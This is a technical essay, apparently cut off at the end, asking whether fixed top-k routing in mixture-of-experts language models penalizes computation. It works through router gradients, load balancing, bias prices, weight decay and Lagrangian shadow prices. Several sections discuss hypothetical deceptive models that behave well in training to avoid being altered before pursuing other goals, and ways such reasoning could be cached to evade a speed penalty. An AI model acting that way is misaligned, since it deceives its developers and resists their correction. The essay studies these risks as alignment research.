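# Does fixed top-k expert routing penalize computation or only cap it?

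## How mixture-of-experts models spend computation, and what a speed prior is

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of its input. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel et al., 2026) describes this design as standard in large language models. Usually, the designer chooses the number of experts that run, k, before training, and k is the same for every piece of text. A speed prior is a preference, among algorithms that fit the same data, for those that need less computation. Some researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have hoped that a speed prior would steer training away from deceptive models. It is not obvious whether a fixed k creates a speed prior.

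A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes this vector through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every possible next token.

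Training adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers by which the layers multiply their inputs. At each position in the training text, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient of the loss describes how a small increase in each parameter would change the loss, and each training step shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. The loss has no term for the number of multiplications used to make the prediction.

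### Inside an expert layer

In some or all layers, a mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward part with N experts, each a feed-forward network of its own, and a router, a small learned function that scores the experts. When a token's vector x arrives, the router computes a score for each expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the others. Each selected expert processes x in full. The layer then converts the selected scores into weights that sum to one, multiplies each expert's output by its weight, and adds the results to x. In the notation of Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, slightly simplified, the output is

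$$y = x + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of expert i, $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of the k selected experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert i and $g_i$ is its weight. Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token without any selection, and whose outputs join the sum.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The experts with scores 2 and 1 run, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the top two scores were 6 and 1 instead, the weights would be about 0.993 and 0.007. The second expert would then contribute almost nothing, but it would perform just as much computation, because the weight only scales its output.

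Training changes both what the experts compute and which of them run. Only the experts that processed a token receive a gradient from it, and the router receives one through the weights. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) explains that routers tend to direct most tokens to a small subset of experts without a counterweight, so developers usually add a load-balancing loss or a similar device to spread the tokens out. The value of k, which is an integer in the model's configuration like the number of layers, receives no gradient.

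Real models implement routing in different ways. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 896 experts in each expert layer. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes a layer that adds a correction bias to each score when it picks the top 16, then computes the weights from the scores without the bias. A projection first halves the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, which makes each routed expert smaller, while two shared experts work on the full vector. In the newest series from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, a fixed hash function of the token's identity picks the experts in the first three expert layers, and a learned router picks them in the rest (DeepSeek-AI, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*). These choices affect which experts run, but the number that run stays constant in both models.

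Since only k of the N experts run, a model stores far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Li approximates the active parameters, those that take part in processing one token, as

$$A \approx D + S + \frac{k}{N}\,R$$

where A is the number of active parameters, D counts the parameters outside the experts, S those of the shared experts and R those of all the selectable experts together. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a parameter count detailed enough to check the formula. That model has 23 expert layers, each with 128 routed experts of about 10 million parameters and one shared expert twice as large, and k is 6. The routed experts hold 29.4 billion parameters in all, of which 6/128, or 1.38 billion, are active. The shared experts add 0.46 billion and the rest of the model 1.92 billion. The sum is 3.75 billion, out of 31.75 billion stored. Its developers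 also quote 3.31 billion, a figure that leaves out the input embeddings, a table from which the model merely reads one row per token. Published counts of active parameters follow different conventions of this kind, so small differences between models mean little.

The table below covers only models with published figures. The 2025 figures come from Li, except for Kimi K2's active count, which is the more rounded figure from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). The 2026 figures come from the developers' own documents: *DeepSeek-V4*, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and Kimi's model card for K3. The last column is the ratio of the two before it.

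| Model | Year | Routed experts per expert layer (N) | Experts run per token (k) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 128 | 4 | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 128 | 8 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 384 | 8 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 256 | 6 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
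| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 384 | 6 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 256 | 8 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 896 | 16 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Every row has a single k for all tokens, but N has changed. *MoRE* (2026) lists Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral AI released in 2024, as having eight experts per layer and running two of them. A.X K2 has 256 routed experts, up from 192 in A.X K1, but both models have 33 billion active parameters. Experiments by Li and colleagues help explain why developers raise N. Across more than 2,000 training runs, on models of up to 6.6 billion parameters, they held the active parameters fixed at each scale and found that performance kept improving as total parameters grew, even when the experts stored 128 times as many parameters as they used per token. Storing another expert takes memory but almost no computation,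 while activating another expert of the same size adds computation on every token.

LongCat-Flash is one exception. Its router picks a fixed number of slots for each token, but some of these are null experts, which do no expert computation, so the active parameters range from 18.6 to 31.3 billion per token. Li treats such designs as a branch off the main line, and points out that a limit on average computation does not guarantee response times, because tokens that need more computation may arrive together.

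### What "cheaper" can mean

Many algorithms can fit the same training data but may give different outputs on inputs outside it. A prior ranks candidate algorithms before the data come in, and this ranking determines which of the algorithms that fit is chosen. A simplicity prior favours algorithms with short descriptions, and a speed prior favours algorithms that need little computation. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, uses "the speed prior" for a whole class of priors in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), because computation can be measured in several ways and an algorithm that needs little by one measure can need a lot by another.

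A program that adds up 1,024 numbers with a loop takes about a thousand steps, though it can be written in a few lines of code. The number of steps is its running time. If running time differs between inputs, one can count the worst case or the average. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple operations without loops. Its size is the number of operations, and its depth is the longest sequence of operations that must happen in order. A circuit that adds 1,024 numbers two at a time needs 1,023 additions. If the additions form a chain, each waits for the one before, so the depth is also 1,023. If the circuit adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on, the depth falls to 10 while the size stays at 1,023. The number of parameters is a separate measure of how much the algorithm stores. Storing more can reduce the computation needed. For example, a table with the answer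 to every possible input would be astronomically large but would need hardly any arithmetic.

A forward pass on one token is a circuit in this sense, and top-k routing fixes only some of the resources it uses. If the experts have equal width, k fixes the size of their part of the circuit, which is the number of operations they execute per token. This number is the same for every token, so the worst case equals the average. Depth depends on the number of layers, which the designer chooses whether or not the model has experts. The k experts in a layer run in parallel, so a larger k increases size but not depth. The number of stored parameters depends on N and can grow while k stays fixed.

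Attention also lies outside the budget, and the computation it needs per token grows with the length of the text until it can make up most of the total. DeepSeek-AI estimate that with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs only 27% of the operations per token that their earlier V3.2 needed, because its attention design uses less computation. This is despite V4-Pro having more active parameters (49 billion against 37 billion). "Fixed computation per token" is therefore only a loose description of the whole model, though it is accurate for the experts.

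The hardware can also execute more operations than the learned algorithm needs. An expert whose output has a weight of 0.007 executes as many operations as one whose output has a weight of 0.993, and some operations within a trained expert may hardly affect the result. Top-k routing fixes the number of operations the hardware executes, whereas a speed prior ranks algorithms by the number they need. A model could in principle learn an algorithm that needs few operations even though the hardware always executes many.

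### Hubinger's case for and against speed priors

Speed is of interest because training loss alone cannot distinguish between some models with different goals. Imagine two models that write equally good code during training. One aims to write good code. The other has a different goal, and writes good code to keep its developers from altering it before it can act on that goal. The two models have the same behaviour and loss in training, but their computation may differ. Both have to work out how to write the code, but the deceptive model also has to work out that writing good code serves its other goal for now. Hubinger describes this as a more indirect form of planning, and a prior that penalizes computation would penalize the extra step. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later tried to estimate how much extra computation it would require.

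Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra make a related argument in their report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even where a human overseer would be fooled. A model trained to answer questions might become a "direct translator", which answers from its own internal model of the world, or a "human imitator", which gives the answer a human would believe. The imitator has to simulate a human's inferences for every question, while the translator can reuse computation the model has already done, so a speed prior might favor the translator. Hubinger finds the argument fragile, partly because it needs human inference to be too hard to reproduce perfectly on the training data. The translator must also save enough computation, compared with every other way of answering, to offset any additional complexity it has.

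He also draws on biology, noting that compared with a computer, the brain has a lot of memory close at hand and runs very slowly in series. It can therefore store information easily but takes a long time to carry out long chains of computation. He argues that if humans are reasonably good at generalizing, a prior weighted towards speed cannot be hopeless. But he adds that much of what people value in humans may come from other, hard-wired features of the brain.

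Hubinger gives more weight to the objections to a speed prior. A strong enough preference for speed selects a lookup table that has memorized the training data and is useless outside it. Less extreme failures to generalize are also easy to construct. In his example, a model simulates spheres bouncing in a box, and most spheres in the training data interact only with their near neighbours. A simplicity prior favours a general rule for collisions between any two spheres, while a speed prior favours checking only the neighbours, which is faster but fails once the spheres start to mix. More varied training data would help, and so would adding a preference for simplicity, but someone would then have to choose the balance between speed and simplicity, and nobody knows which balance would rule out deception. The non-deceptive model might be faster but take so much longer to describe that the mixed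 prior prefers the deceptive one. Using circuit size as the prior partly avoids this problem, because counting a circuit's operations already limits the length of its description, but Hubinger sees no particular reason why the resulting balance should be the right one.

Caching weakens the argument about deception more directly. The extra reasoning requires a lot of computation only if the model repeats it. A model with memory can store the conclusion that it should pursue the training goal and look it up each time. The speed penalty then applies to the lookup rather than the whole deduction.

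Hubinger also considers models that search for an algorithm to solve the problem while they run. The fastest such search stops at algorithms that are easy to find, which tend to be simple, and he thinks simple algorithms are more likely to be deceptive. A speed prior over models could therefore produce a simplicity prior over the algorithms those models find. He concedes that simplicity priors have a similar weakness, since the simplest search may not use the same measure of simplicity that was used to select it.

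His experimental evidence is double descent, a pattern in which larger models first perform better on new data, then worse as they approach the size at which they can just fit the training set, then better again. If smaller models are treated as faster, the fastest model that fits the training set is at the worst point on this curve. Hubinger notes that penalizing depth instead of size avoids this problem, because models with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. One commenter objected to treating size as a measure of speed, arguing that double-descent experiments vary width and that networks of equal depth run at about the same speed. This is a reasonable objection for elapsed time on parallel hardware, but it does not apply to the total number of operations, which k limits.

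Hubinger doubts that a speed prior could solve alignment problems alone, but he expects that a move towards speed would on balance increase safety, perhaps with some loss of performance. He wrote about neural networks in general, and his objections about lookup tables and caching are stronger for expert layers, because these layers use little computation relative to how much they store. Kimi K3 stores about 27 parameters for each one it uses on a token, and a larger N would leave more room for memorized answers, or for a stored conclusion about which goal to pursue, with hardly any more computation per token. If top-k routing does favour algorithms that compute less, it probably favours some that look things up as well as some that reason more directly.

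It is an open question whether a fixed k makes training favor algorithms that need less computation, or only limits how much computation one forward pass can hold. One view is that the budget is only a cap, so an algorithm that already fits within it gains nothing by becoming smaller. Another is that scarcity makes the cap act as a penalty, because computation used for one purpose is unavailable for another that would lower the loss. A third is that a penalty exists only where the number of experts can vary from token to token and something in training controls that number.

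## The view that a fixed budget only caps computation

In a 2022 discussion on an AI alignment forum about why it is hard for training to find learning algorithms better than gradient descent, a commenter argued that a limit on computation is only a cap. The commenter accepted that every network has a cutoff, since it cannot run an algorithm that needs more computation than it provides, but argued that ordinary training does not select for speed below that cutoff. If faster algorithms do have an advantage there, it comes from regularization, which discourages large or needlessly complicated sets of parameters during training. The commenter thought that regularization works much more like a preference for simple algorithms than a preference for fast ones.

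The comment was about neural networks in general and did not discuss experts. Applied to an expert layer, it becomes the checkable claim that neither the training loss nor the terms developers usually add to it depend on how many operations the k selected experts need.

### What the router's gradient contains

The router determines which experts run, so a preference for less computation might be expected to appear in its gradient. Let m be the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, so that the layer's output is y = x + m. The weights sum to one, so raising the score $s_i$ raises the weight of expert i and lowers the weights of the other selected experts. Differentiating the softmax gives a rate of $g_i(1-g_i)$ for the expert's own weight and $-g_i g_j$ for the weight of another selected expert j. The effect on m is therefore

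$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_i} = g_i E_i(x) - g_i\sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} g_j E_j(x) = g_i\bigl(E_i(x) - m\bigr)$$

and the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss L:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = g_i\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\bigl(E_i(x) - m\bigr)\right)$$

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the products. The gradient depends on the expert's weight, how the loss responds to the layer's output, and how far the expert's output is from the weighted sum.

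Suppose two experts, A and B, run on a token with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and for simplicity their outputs are single numbers, 1 for A and 3 for B. Their weighted sum m is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. If the target for m is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.02 and its derivative with respect to m is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2. The gradient for A's score is 0.6 × (−0.2) × (1 − 1.8) = +0.096, and for B's score it is 0.4 × (−0.2) × (3 − 1.8) = −0.096. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers A's score and raises B's. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the weights are about 0.55 and 0.45, m is about 1.89, and the loss falls to about 0.006.

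If B could produce the same output with a tenth of the multiplications, every number in the example would stay the same. The gradient for an expert's own parameters doesn't depend on the amount of computation either. It is the product of the expert's weight, the effect of those parameters on the output, and the effect of the output on the loss. An expert also uses the same amount of computation whatever it produces, even if its output is zero.

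The gradients in the example cancel, as they do for any k, because the differences $E_i(x) - m$, weighted by $g_i$, always sum to zero. The loss can therefore raise one selected expert's score only by lowering others. A penalty on computation would probably push down all the scores at once, but this would have no effect under top-k routing, since subtracting the same amount from every score changes neither the ranking nor the weights.

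When k is 1, the single weight is always 1, so the expert's output equals m and the gradient vanishes. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the softmax in this case so that the router can still learn. In experiments by Li and colleagues, models with one active expert did worse than the trend for larger k predicts, even with the same number of active parameters. They suggest this may be because each token then updates the scoring of only one expert, so the router cannot calibrate the experts' scores against each other.

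Many models apply the softmax to all N scores before they select the top k. Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, describe this as the usual order in recent designs. If the model does not rescale the selected weights afterwards, they sum to less than one, and the scores of experts that did not run also receive a gradient. For an expert with probability $p_i$, that gradient is $-p_i$ times the dot product of $\partial L/\partial y$ and m. Training can then weaken the combined output of the experts by moving probability to those outside the top k. The layer still runs k experts and only multiplies their outputs by smaller numbers, so this saves no computation.

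### A penalty on a constant

A developer who wanted to penalize computation could add λk to the loss, where λ is a positive number. With λ = 0.01 and k = 8, this adds 0.08 whatever the parameters are, so differences in loss between models do not change. The derivative of λk with respect to any parameter is zero, so each training step is exactly what it would have been without the penalty. The same is true if the penalty counts experts over all layers and tokens, because the numbers of layers and tokens do not depend on the parameters either.

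Developers do consider computation when they choose k. Li and colleagues recount that Lepikhin and colleagues chose two active experts in 2020, after finding that more brought only marginal gains and that using only one reduced performance. Fedus and colleagues later chose one, and Zoph and colleagues then found that two did better when balancing was properly configured. These researchers weighed lower loss against more computation by comparing whole designs, and k stayed constant within each training run. A developer can therefore strongly prefer models that use little computation without making gradient descent favor algorithms that do.

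### What load balancing penalizes

The load-balancing loss is the most obvious candidate for a hidden computation penalty, because it makes the training loss depend on how the model uses its experts. It counteracts a cycle, described by Han and Zhong, in which the router prefers experts that have had more training, so these receive more tokens and train further while the others fall behind. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, studied this effect in models with 32 experts per layer by counting how many different experts the models used on 77 million tokens of validation text. The count shrank during training without a balancing loss, while all the experts stayed in use with one, but four experts ran on every token in both cases.

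The most common balancing loss comes from *Switch Transformers* (2021), which describes a design with k = 1. For a layer with N experts, it is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens the router sends to expert i, $P_i$ is the average probability the router assigns to expert i over a batch, and α sets the strength of the term. *Switch Transformers* tested values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main loss. For larger k, Chen and colleagues divide the token counts by k, so that $f_i$ is expert i's share of all assignments.

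A layer with eight experts and k = 2 makes 2,000 assignments for a batch of 1,000 tokens. If the router uses the experts evenly, each receives 250 assignments, so every $f_i$ is 1/8. If every $P_i$ is also 1/8, the score before multiplying by α is 8 × 8 × (1/8 × 1/8) = 1. If the router instead sends every token to the same two experts and splits the probability equally between them, $f_i$ and $P_i$ are 1/2 for those two and zero for the rest, and the score is 8 × 2 × (1/2 × 1/2) = 4. With α = 0.01, even use adds 0.01 to the loss and collapse adds 0.04, although the layer performs 2,000 expert evaluations in both cases.

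Changing k confirms that the score does not measure computation. An evenly used layer scores 1 whether k is 1, 2 or 4, though it performs 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 evaluations respectively. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) does not divide by k, so an evenly used layer scores k instead. Within a training run, this convention only multiplies the balancing gradient by a constant, which a smaller α would undo, so it does not add a penalty for each active expert.

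A score of 1 is the minimum for each of these values of k if the experts with larger shares of the assignments also have higher average probabilities. They usually do, but the formula does not guarantee it. Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and k = 1. The router gives A a probability of 0.51 on 60% of tokens and 0.01 on the other 40%. A then receives 60% of the tokens with an average probability of 0.31, while B receives 40% with an average of 0.69. The score is 2 × (0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.69), or about 0.92. This exception does not favor less computation, since one expert still runs on each token.

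The gradient of this loss is also informative. The shares $f_i$ come from counting discrete choices, so the gradient flows only through the probabilities. For one token in a batch of T, it is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{balance}}}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\alpha N}{T}\,p_i\left(f_i - \sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j p_j\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the router gives expert i for that token. This has the same form as the router's gradient from the main loss, with an expert's popularity in place of its output. It lowers the scores of experts that are more popular than the average for this token, and raises the others. When all the experts are equally popular, the gradient is zero, whatever k is.

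Balancing can make the model faster, but it doesn't change the number of operations. If each of the eight experts sits on its own processor, collapse leaves two processors with 1,000 evaluations each and the other six idle. Even use gives each processor 250, so the layer finishes in roughly a quarter of the time. This speedup is a major reason developers balance the load, though it depends on where the other tokens in the batch go. Balancing rewards even use of hardware, regardless of how much computation an algorithm needs. Two models that spread their tokens equally well therefore receive the same balancing score, even if one solves the task with far fewer of the operations its experts execute.

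Teng and colleagues make a related distinction between allocating tokens and making the experts good at processing them. They changed the training loss to give more weight to experts with high losses, but did not change the routing rule or the computation per token. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, the average score over seven tasks rose from 0.6625 to 0.6767. Omi and colleagues replaced the usual balancing loss with one that encourages the router to send similar tokens to similar experts. They reached the same loss with about 36% fewer training tokens, while still running four of 32 experts per token in each layer. Both changes affected what the experts learned, and neither loss included a term for the number of operations.

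### When balancing increases computation

Some implementations limit how many assignments an expert can process in one batch. The limit is the load under perfectly even use, multiplied by a capacity factor. Li and colleagues describe a capacity factor of 2 as common. In the example with eight experts, the even load is 250, so that factor allows each expert 500 assignments. The layer sends any excess assignments to the next best expert with room or drops them. A token skips the expert for each dropped assignment, and if it loses all its assignments, it goes straight to the next layer.

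| | Even use of eight experts | Collapse onto two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing score | 1 | 4 |
| Assignments made by the router | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Assignments processed without a limit | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Assignments processed with a limit of 500 per expert, if the excess drops out | 2,000 | 1,000 |

With the limit in place, the two popular experts process 500 assignments each and together drop the other 1,000. If both drop the same 500 tokens, half of the batch receives no expert computation in this layer. As the router moves from collapse to even use, the balancing score falls from 4 to 1 and the number of processed assignments doubles. A computation penalty would instead be lower for the collapsed layer. This is the strongest evidence in the design of these models that balancing is not a speed prior, because the amount of expert computation can vary here and the balancing loss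 favours more of it.

Developers want the extra computation because it improves quality. *Switch Transformers* found that low rates of dropped tokens were important for scaling up expert models. Li and colleagues found that "dropless" routing, which processes every assignment, gave a small but consistent gain over routing that can drop tokens. A large capacity factor is an imperfect substitute for dropless routing. With a factor of 2, the eight experts have room for 4,000 assignments but receive only 2,000. At least half the room stays empty, and an expert can still overflow if it is popular enough.

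### Prices that leave computation free

A balancing loss can interfere with the main task, because its gradient may push a token away from the expert that suits it best. DeepSeek developed an alternative that works outside the loss and used it to train V3 and V4. In the procedure Han and Zhong describe, the router adds a bias to each expert's score, as in Kimi K3, and uses the biased scores only to select experts. The biases start at zero. After each batch, the procedure lowers an expert's bias by a small step, such as 0.001, if the expert received more than an even share of assignments, and raises it by the same step if the expert received less. Gradient descent treats the biases as constants.

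Suppose a token has one of its k expert places left to fill, and the candidates B and C score 0.30 and 0.29. At first, B runs. If B is overloaded and C is underloaded for six batches in a row, their biases become −0.006 and +0.006. Their totals are then 0.294 and 0.296, so C runs instead. A token with a stronger preference for B would stay with it, so the biases move the tokens that lose least by switching.

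Han and Zhong show that this procedure is a primal-dual method, a standard technique for allocating scarce resources. Let $a_{ti}$ be the score of expert i on token t, and let $r_{ti}$ be 1 if the expert runs on that token and 0 otherwise. The allocation problem is to choose the assignments with the highest total score, subject to two conditions: every token has exactly k experts, and every expert has exactly kT/N tokens. A primal-dual method attaches a price to a condition and adjusts the price until the condition holds. Here the biases $b_i$ serve as the prices for the condition on each expert's load, and the method alternates between choosing assignments and updating biases. The quantity it works with is

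$$\sum_{t,i}(a_{ti} + b_i)\,r_{ti} - \frac{kT}{N}\sum_i b_i$$

A popular expert gets a negative bias, which penalizes its use. If these penalties reflected computation as well as popularity, the method might provide a speed prior after all.

The biases do not penalize computation, because only the differences between them affect routing. Adding a constant c to every bias raises all the totals for a token by c, so the same k experts are selected. The value of the formula doesn't change either. The kT assignments raise the first sum by ckT, and the N biases raise the amount subtracted by (kT/N) × Nc, which is also ckT. In the example with 1,000 tokens, eight experts and k = 2, the two changes are 2,000c and 8 × 250c. A penalty on computation would shift the bias of every expert of equal size by the same amount, so it would not change the routing unless the pool also contained null experts exempt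 from the penalty.

In the full problem, the constraint that every token has k experts has its own Lagrange multiplier. Han and Zhong drop it from the formula because it is the same for every expert a token could choose and so cannot change their ranking. It is the only multiplier that concerns how many experts a token uses, and routing does not require computing it. Some of their results assume that scores stay constant from batch to batch, which is unrealistic during training. The ranking argument does not need this assumption, because adding the same constant to every expert's score leaves the ranking for any single token unchanged.

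The method of Chen and colleagues also gives each expert a price, which they interpret as its accumulated congestion. Their balancing term multiplies each expert's average probability by its price and adds up the results. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising every price by c adds c to the loss but doesn't change its gradient. In the version they recommend, the price is the logarithm of the expert's average past probability, plus one, so with eight evenly used experts every price is about −1.08. A negative price for computation would reward the model for computing, but the sign of a congestion price is irrelevant because only the differences between prices affect the gradient. An expert with an average past probability of 1/2 has a price about 1.39 higher than one with 1/8, and this difference shifts probability towards the less-used expert.

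The evidence on how well bias-based balancing works is mixed, but the choice of balancing method does not affect the number of experts that run. In Teng and colleagues' experiments with 10.3-billion-parameter models, those with the usual balancing loss averaged 0.6625 over seven tasks, compared with 0.6431 for those with biases. Li and colleagues found that most combinations of balancing loss and bias performed about equally well with up to 512 experts. They add that DeepSeek itself combined the biases with a weak balancing loss.

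### Whether weight decay favours faster circuits

The 2022 comment concedes that regularization can favour circuits that depend on fewer parameters, and that such circuits might run faster after further optimization. An opponent of the cap view could argue that even if the budget creates no preference for less computation, ordinary training might create one through weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. In simple gradient descent, this has the same effect as adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters.

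Han and Zhong trained 216 one-billion-parameter models while searching for good settings and got their best results with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001. In the usual implementation, each step shrinks a parameter by the product of these two numbers, or one part in 100,000. At a constant learning rate, a parameter that received no gradient would fall to about 37% of its original value over the 100,000 steps of a run. Weight decay is therefore strong enough to shrink parameters that don't help reduce the loss.

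The objection is most convincing for a model without experts, where each parameter of a feed-forward layer is used in one multiplication per token. A circuit that depends on half as many parameters therefore needs about half as many operations. If weight decay favours circuits with few parameters, it could create a speed prior over circuit size without any term for running time.

But a smaller circuit does not make an expert layer run faster. Suppose an expert has 1,000 hidden units, the numbers it computes between its input and its output, and weight decay has reduced the parameters of 500 of them to zero. Ordinary matrix multiplication processes zeros like any other numbers, so the expert takes as long as before. To save time, an engineer would have to remove the idle units after training. The router would also still select k experts for each token. Han and Zhong's search varied weight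 decay from 0.001 to 0.1, and each token went through six of the 64 routed experts at every setting. Their experiments compared load balance and validation loss, so we cannot tell from them whether stronger weight decay led the experts to learn smaller circuits.

It is also doubtful that weight decay reliably favours small circuits, because it penalizes the sum of squared weights rather than the number of parameters. Suppose a layer receives ten identical copies of a number and must pass that number on. It can use one copy with a weight of 1, for a sum of squares of 1, or all ten with weights of 0.1, for a sum of squares of 0.1. Weight decay favours using all ten, which takes ten multiplications instead of one. This advantage disappears when two weights act in sequence, as in a linear hidden unit with one input weight and one output weight. One such unit with both weights at 1 has a sum of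 squares of 2. Two units with all four weights at about 0.71 produce the same output and have the same sum of squares. Whether weight decay concentrates a computation or spreads it out depends on the architecture.

Expert layers further weaken the link between parameters and operations. Weight decay shrinks every stored parameter at every step, even in experts that processed no tokens in the batch. It would therefore tend to penalize a large table of memorized answers spread over hundreds of experts, even though a speed prior would favour it. An algorithm that stores one general rule in a few experts and uses them on most tokens would have fewer parameters to shrink but would be no faster. On this comparison, the commenter is right that regularization acts more like a preference for simplicity than for speed, and the difference grows with the number of experts.

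If weight decay also applies to the router, it can make the selected experts share the work more evenly. For example, if two selected experts have scores of 6 and 1, halving the router's parameters would reduce the scores to 3 and 0.5 and change the experts' mixing weights from about 0.993 and 0.007 to about 0.924 and 0.076. A preference for fewer contributing experts would have the opposite effect.

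Another regularizer, the z-loss, comes closer to a uniform penalty because it responds to the overall level of the scores. Li and colleagues define it as the average over tokens of the squared logarithm of the sum of $e^{s_i}$ over all experts. It is meant to keep router training stable. With eight scores of zero, the logarithm is about 2.08 and its square about 4.32. Subtracting 2.08 from every score reduces the penalty to about zero but leaves the experts' ranking and weights unchanged. The z-loss can therefore lower all the experts' scores together without reducing how many experts the model runs.

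The cap view is well supported for two algorithms that both fit the budget and give the same outputs. They have the same training loss, top-k routing executes the same number of operations for each, and the balancing terms depend only on how the tokens are spread. Regularization may favour one of them, but for reasons only loosely related to its running time. The commenter added that the cutoff would matter a great deal if good parameter settings were rare and barely fit into the network, but judged that they are plentiful in practice. The commenter gave no measurement to support this and was discussing networks in general. The comparison also assumes that the model could do nothing useful with the operations left free by the algorithm that needs fewer. If the model could use them to lower its loss, the budget would have a shadow price, the amount by which the best reachable loss would fall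 if the budget were raised by one unit.

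## The view that scarcity inside the budget acts as a price

If a model has a use for every operation in its budget, an algorithm that wastes some of them leaves fewer for predicting the next token. That raises the loss, so ordinary training selects against the algorithm even though the loss has no term that penalizes computation.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies this argument to deceptive models. He separates two ways extra reasoning might count against a model. The reasoning might worsen performance in training, or gradient descent might favour fast algorithms even when performance is equal. The scarcity argument needs only the effect on performance, so it doesn't require a hidden computation term in the router's gradient or the balancing loss. Carlsmith was writing about neural networks in general, and applying the argument to a budget of k experts takes further steps.

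### The budget as a constraint

Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the operations a model spends on n different jobs while it processes a token, such as recalling a fact or keeping track of a sentence's grammar. Let L be the resulting loss and B the total available, which k fixes for the expert layers. The best allocation minimizes L while the sum of the $c_i$ stays at or below B. The usual method for such problems combines the loss and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

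$$\mathcal{L} = L(c_1,\dots,c_n) + \lambda\Bigl(\sum_i c_i - B\Bigr)$$

A developer would choose the coefficient in the penalty λk, but this λ comes out of the solution. If each further unit spent on a job helps less than the one before, the best allocation satisfies

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i} = \lambda \;\text{ if } c_i > 0, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i} \le \lambda \;\text{ if } c_i = 0, \qquad \lambda\Bigl(B - \sum_i c_i\Bigr) = 0$$

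In the best allocation, a little more computation would lower the loss at the same rate, λ, for every job that receives any. Otherwise, moving computation from a job where it helps less to one where it helps more would lower the loss. A job receives nothing if its first unit of computation would lower the loss at a rate below λ, and λ is zero if part of the budget B is left unused. This rate is also the budget's shadow price, so λ = −dL*/dB, where L* is the lowest reachable loss.

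For example, let the loss be $4/c_1 + 1/c_2$ and the budget 6 units. The best allocation gives 4 units to the first job and 2 to the second, for a loss of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The marginal gain is 0.25 in both jobs (4/4² and 1/2²), so the shadow price is 0.25. If the model diverts one unit to something that doesn't help prediction, the lowest loss it can reach with the other five is 1.8. The diversion raises the loss by 0.3, slightly more than the shadow price, because units become more valuable as they become scarcer.

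Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, used this method to study how a layer divides its neurons among features, which are the properties of the input it represents. In their model, each feature can receive between zero and one dimension of the layer, and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. The most important features receive a full dimension, the least important receive nothing, and those in between share dimensions so that the marginal gain is the same for each. They note that the derivation doesn't depend on how one defines capacity. It does assume that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss, and that every allocation within the limits can be reached by some setting of the parameters.

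Both assumptions are less secure for steps of reasoning than for dimensions of a layer. Scherlis and colleagues also show that under increasing returns, where each unit of capacity makes the next one more useful, every feature receives either a full dimension or nothing. A ten-step deduction may have increasing returns too, since nine of the steps may be worth nothing without the tenth. A model would then gain nothing by shortening the deduction slightly and could save only by removing it altogether.

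### How a price can act through an ordinary gradient

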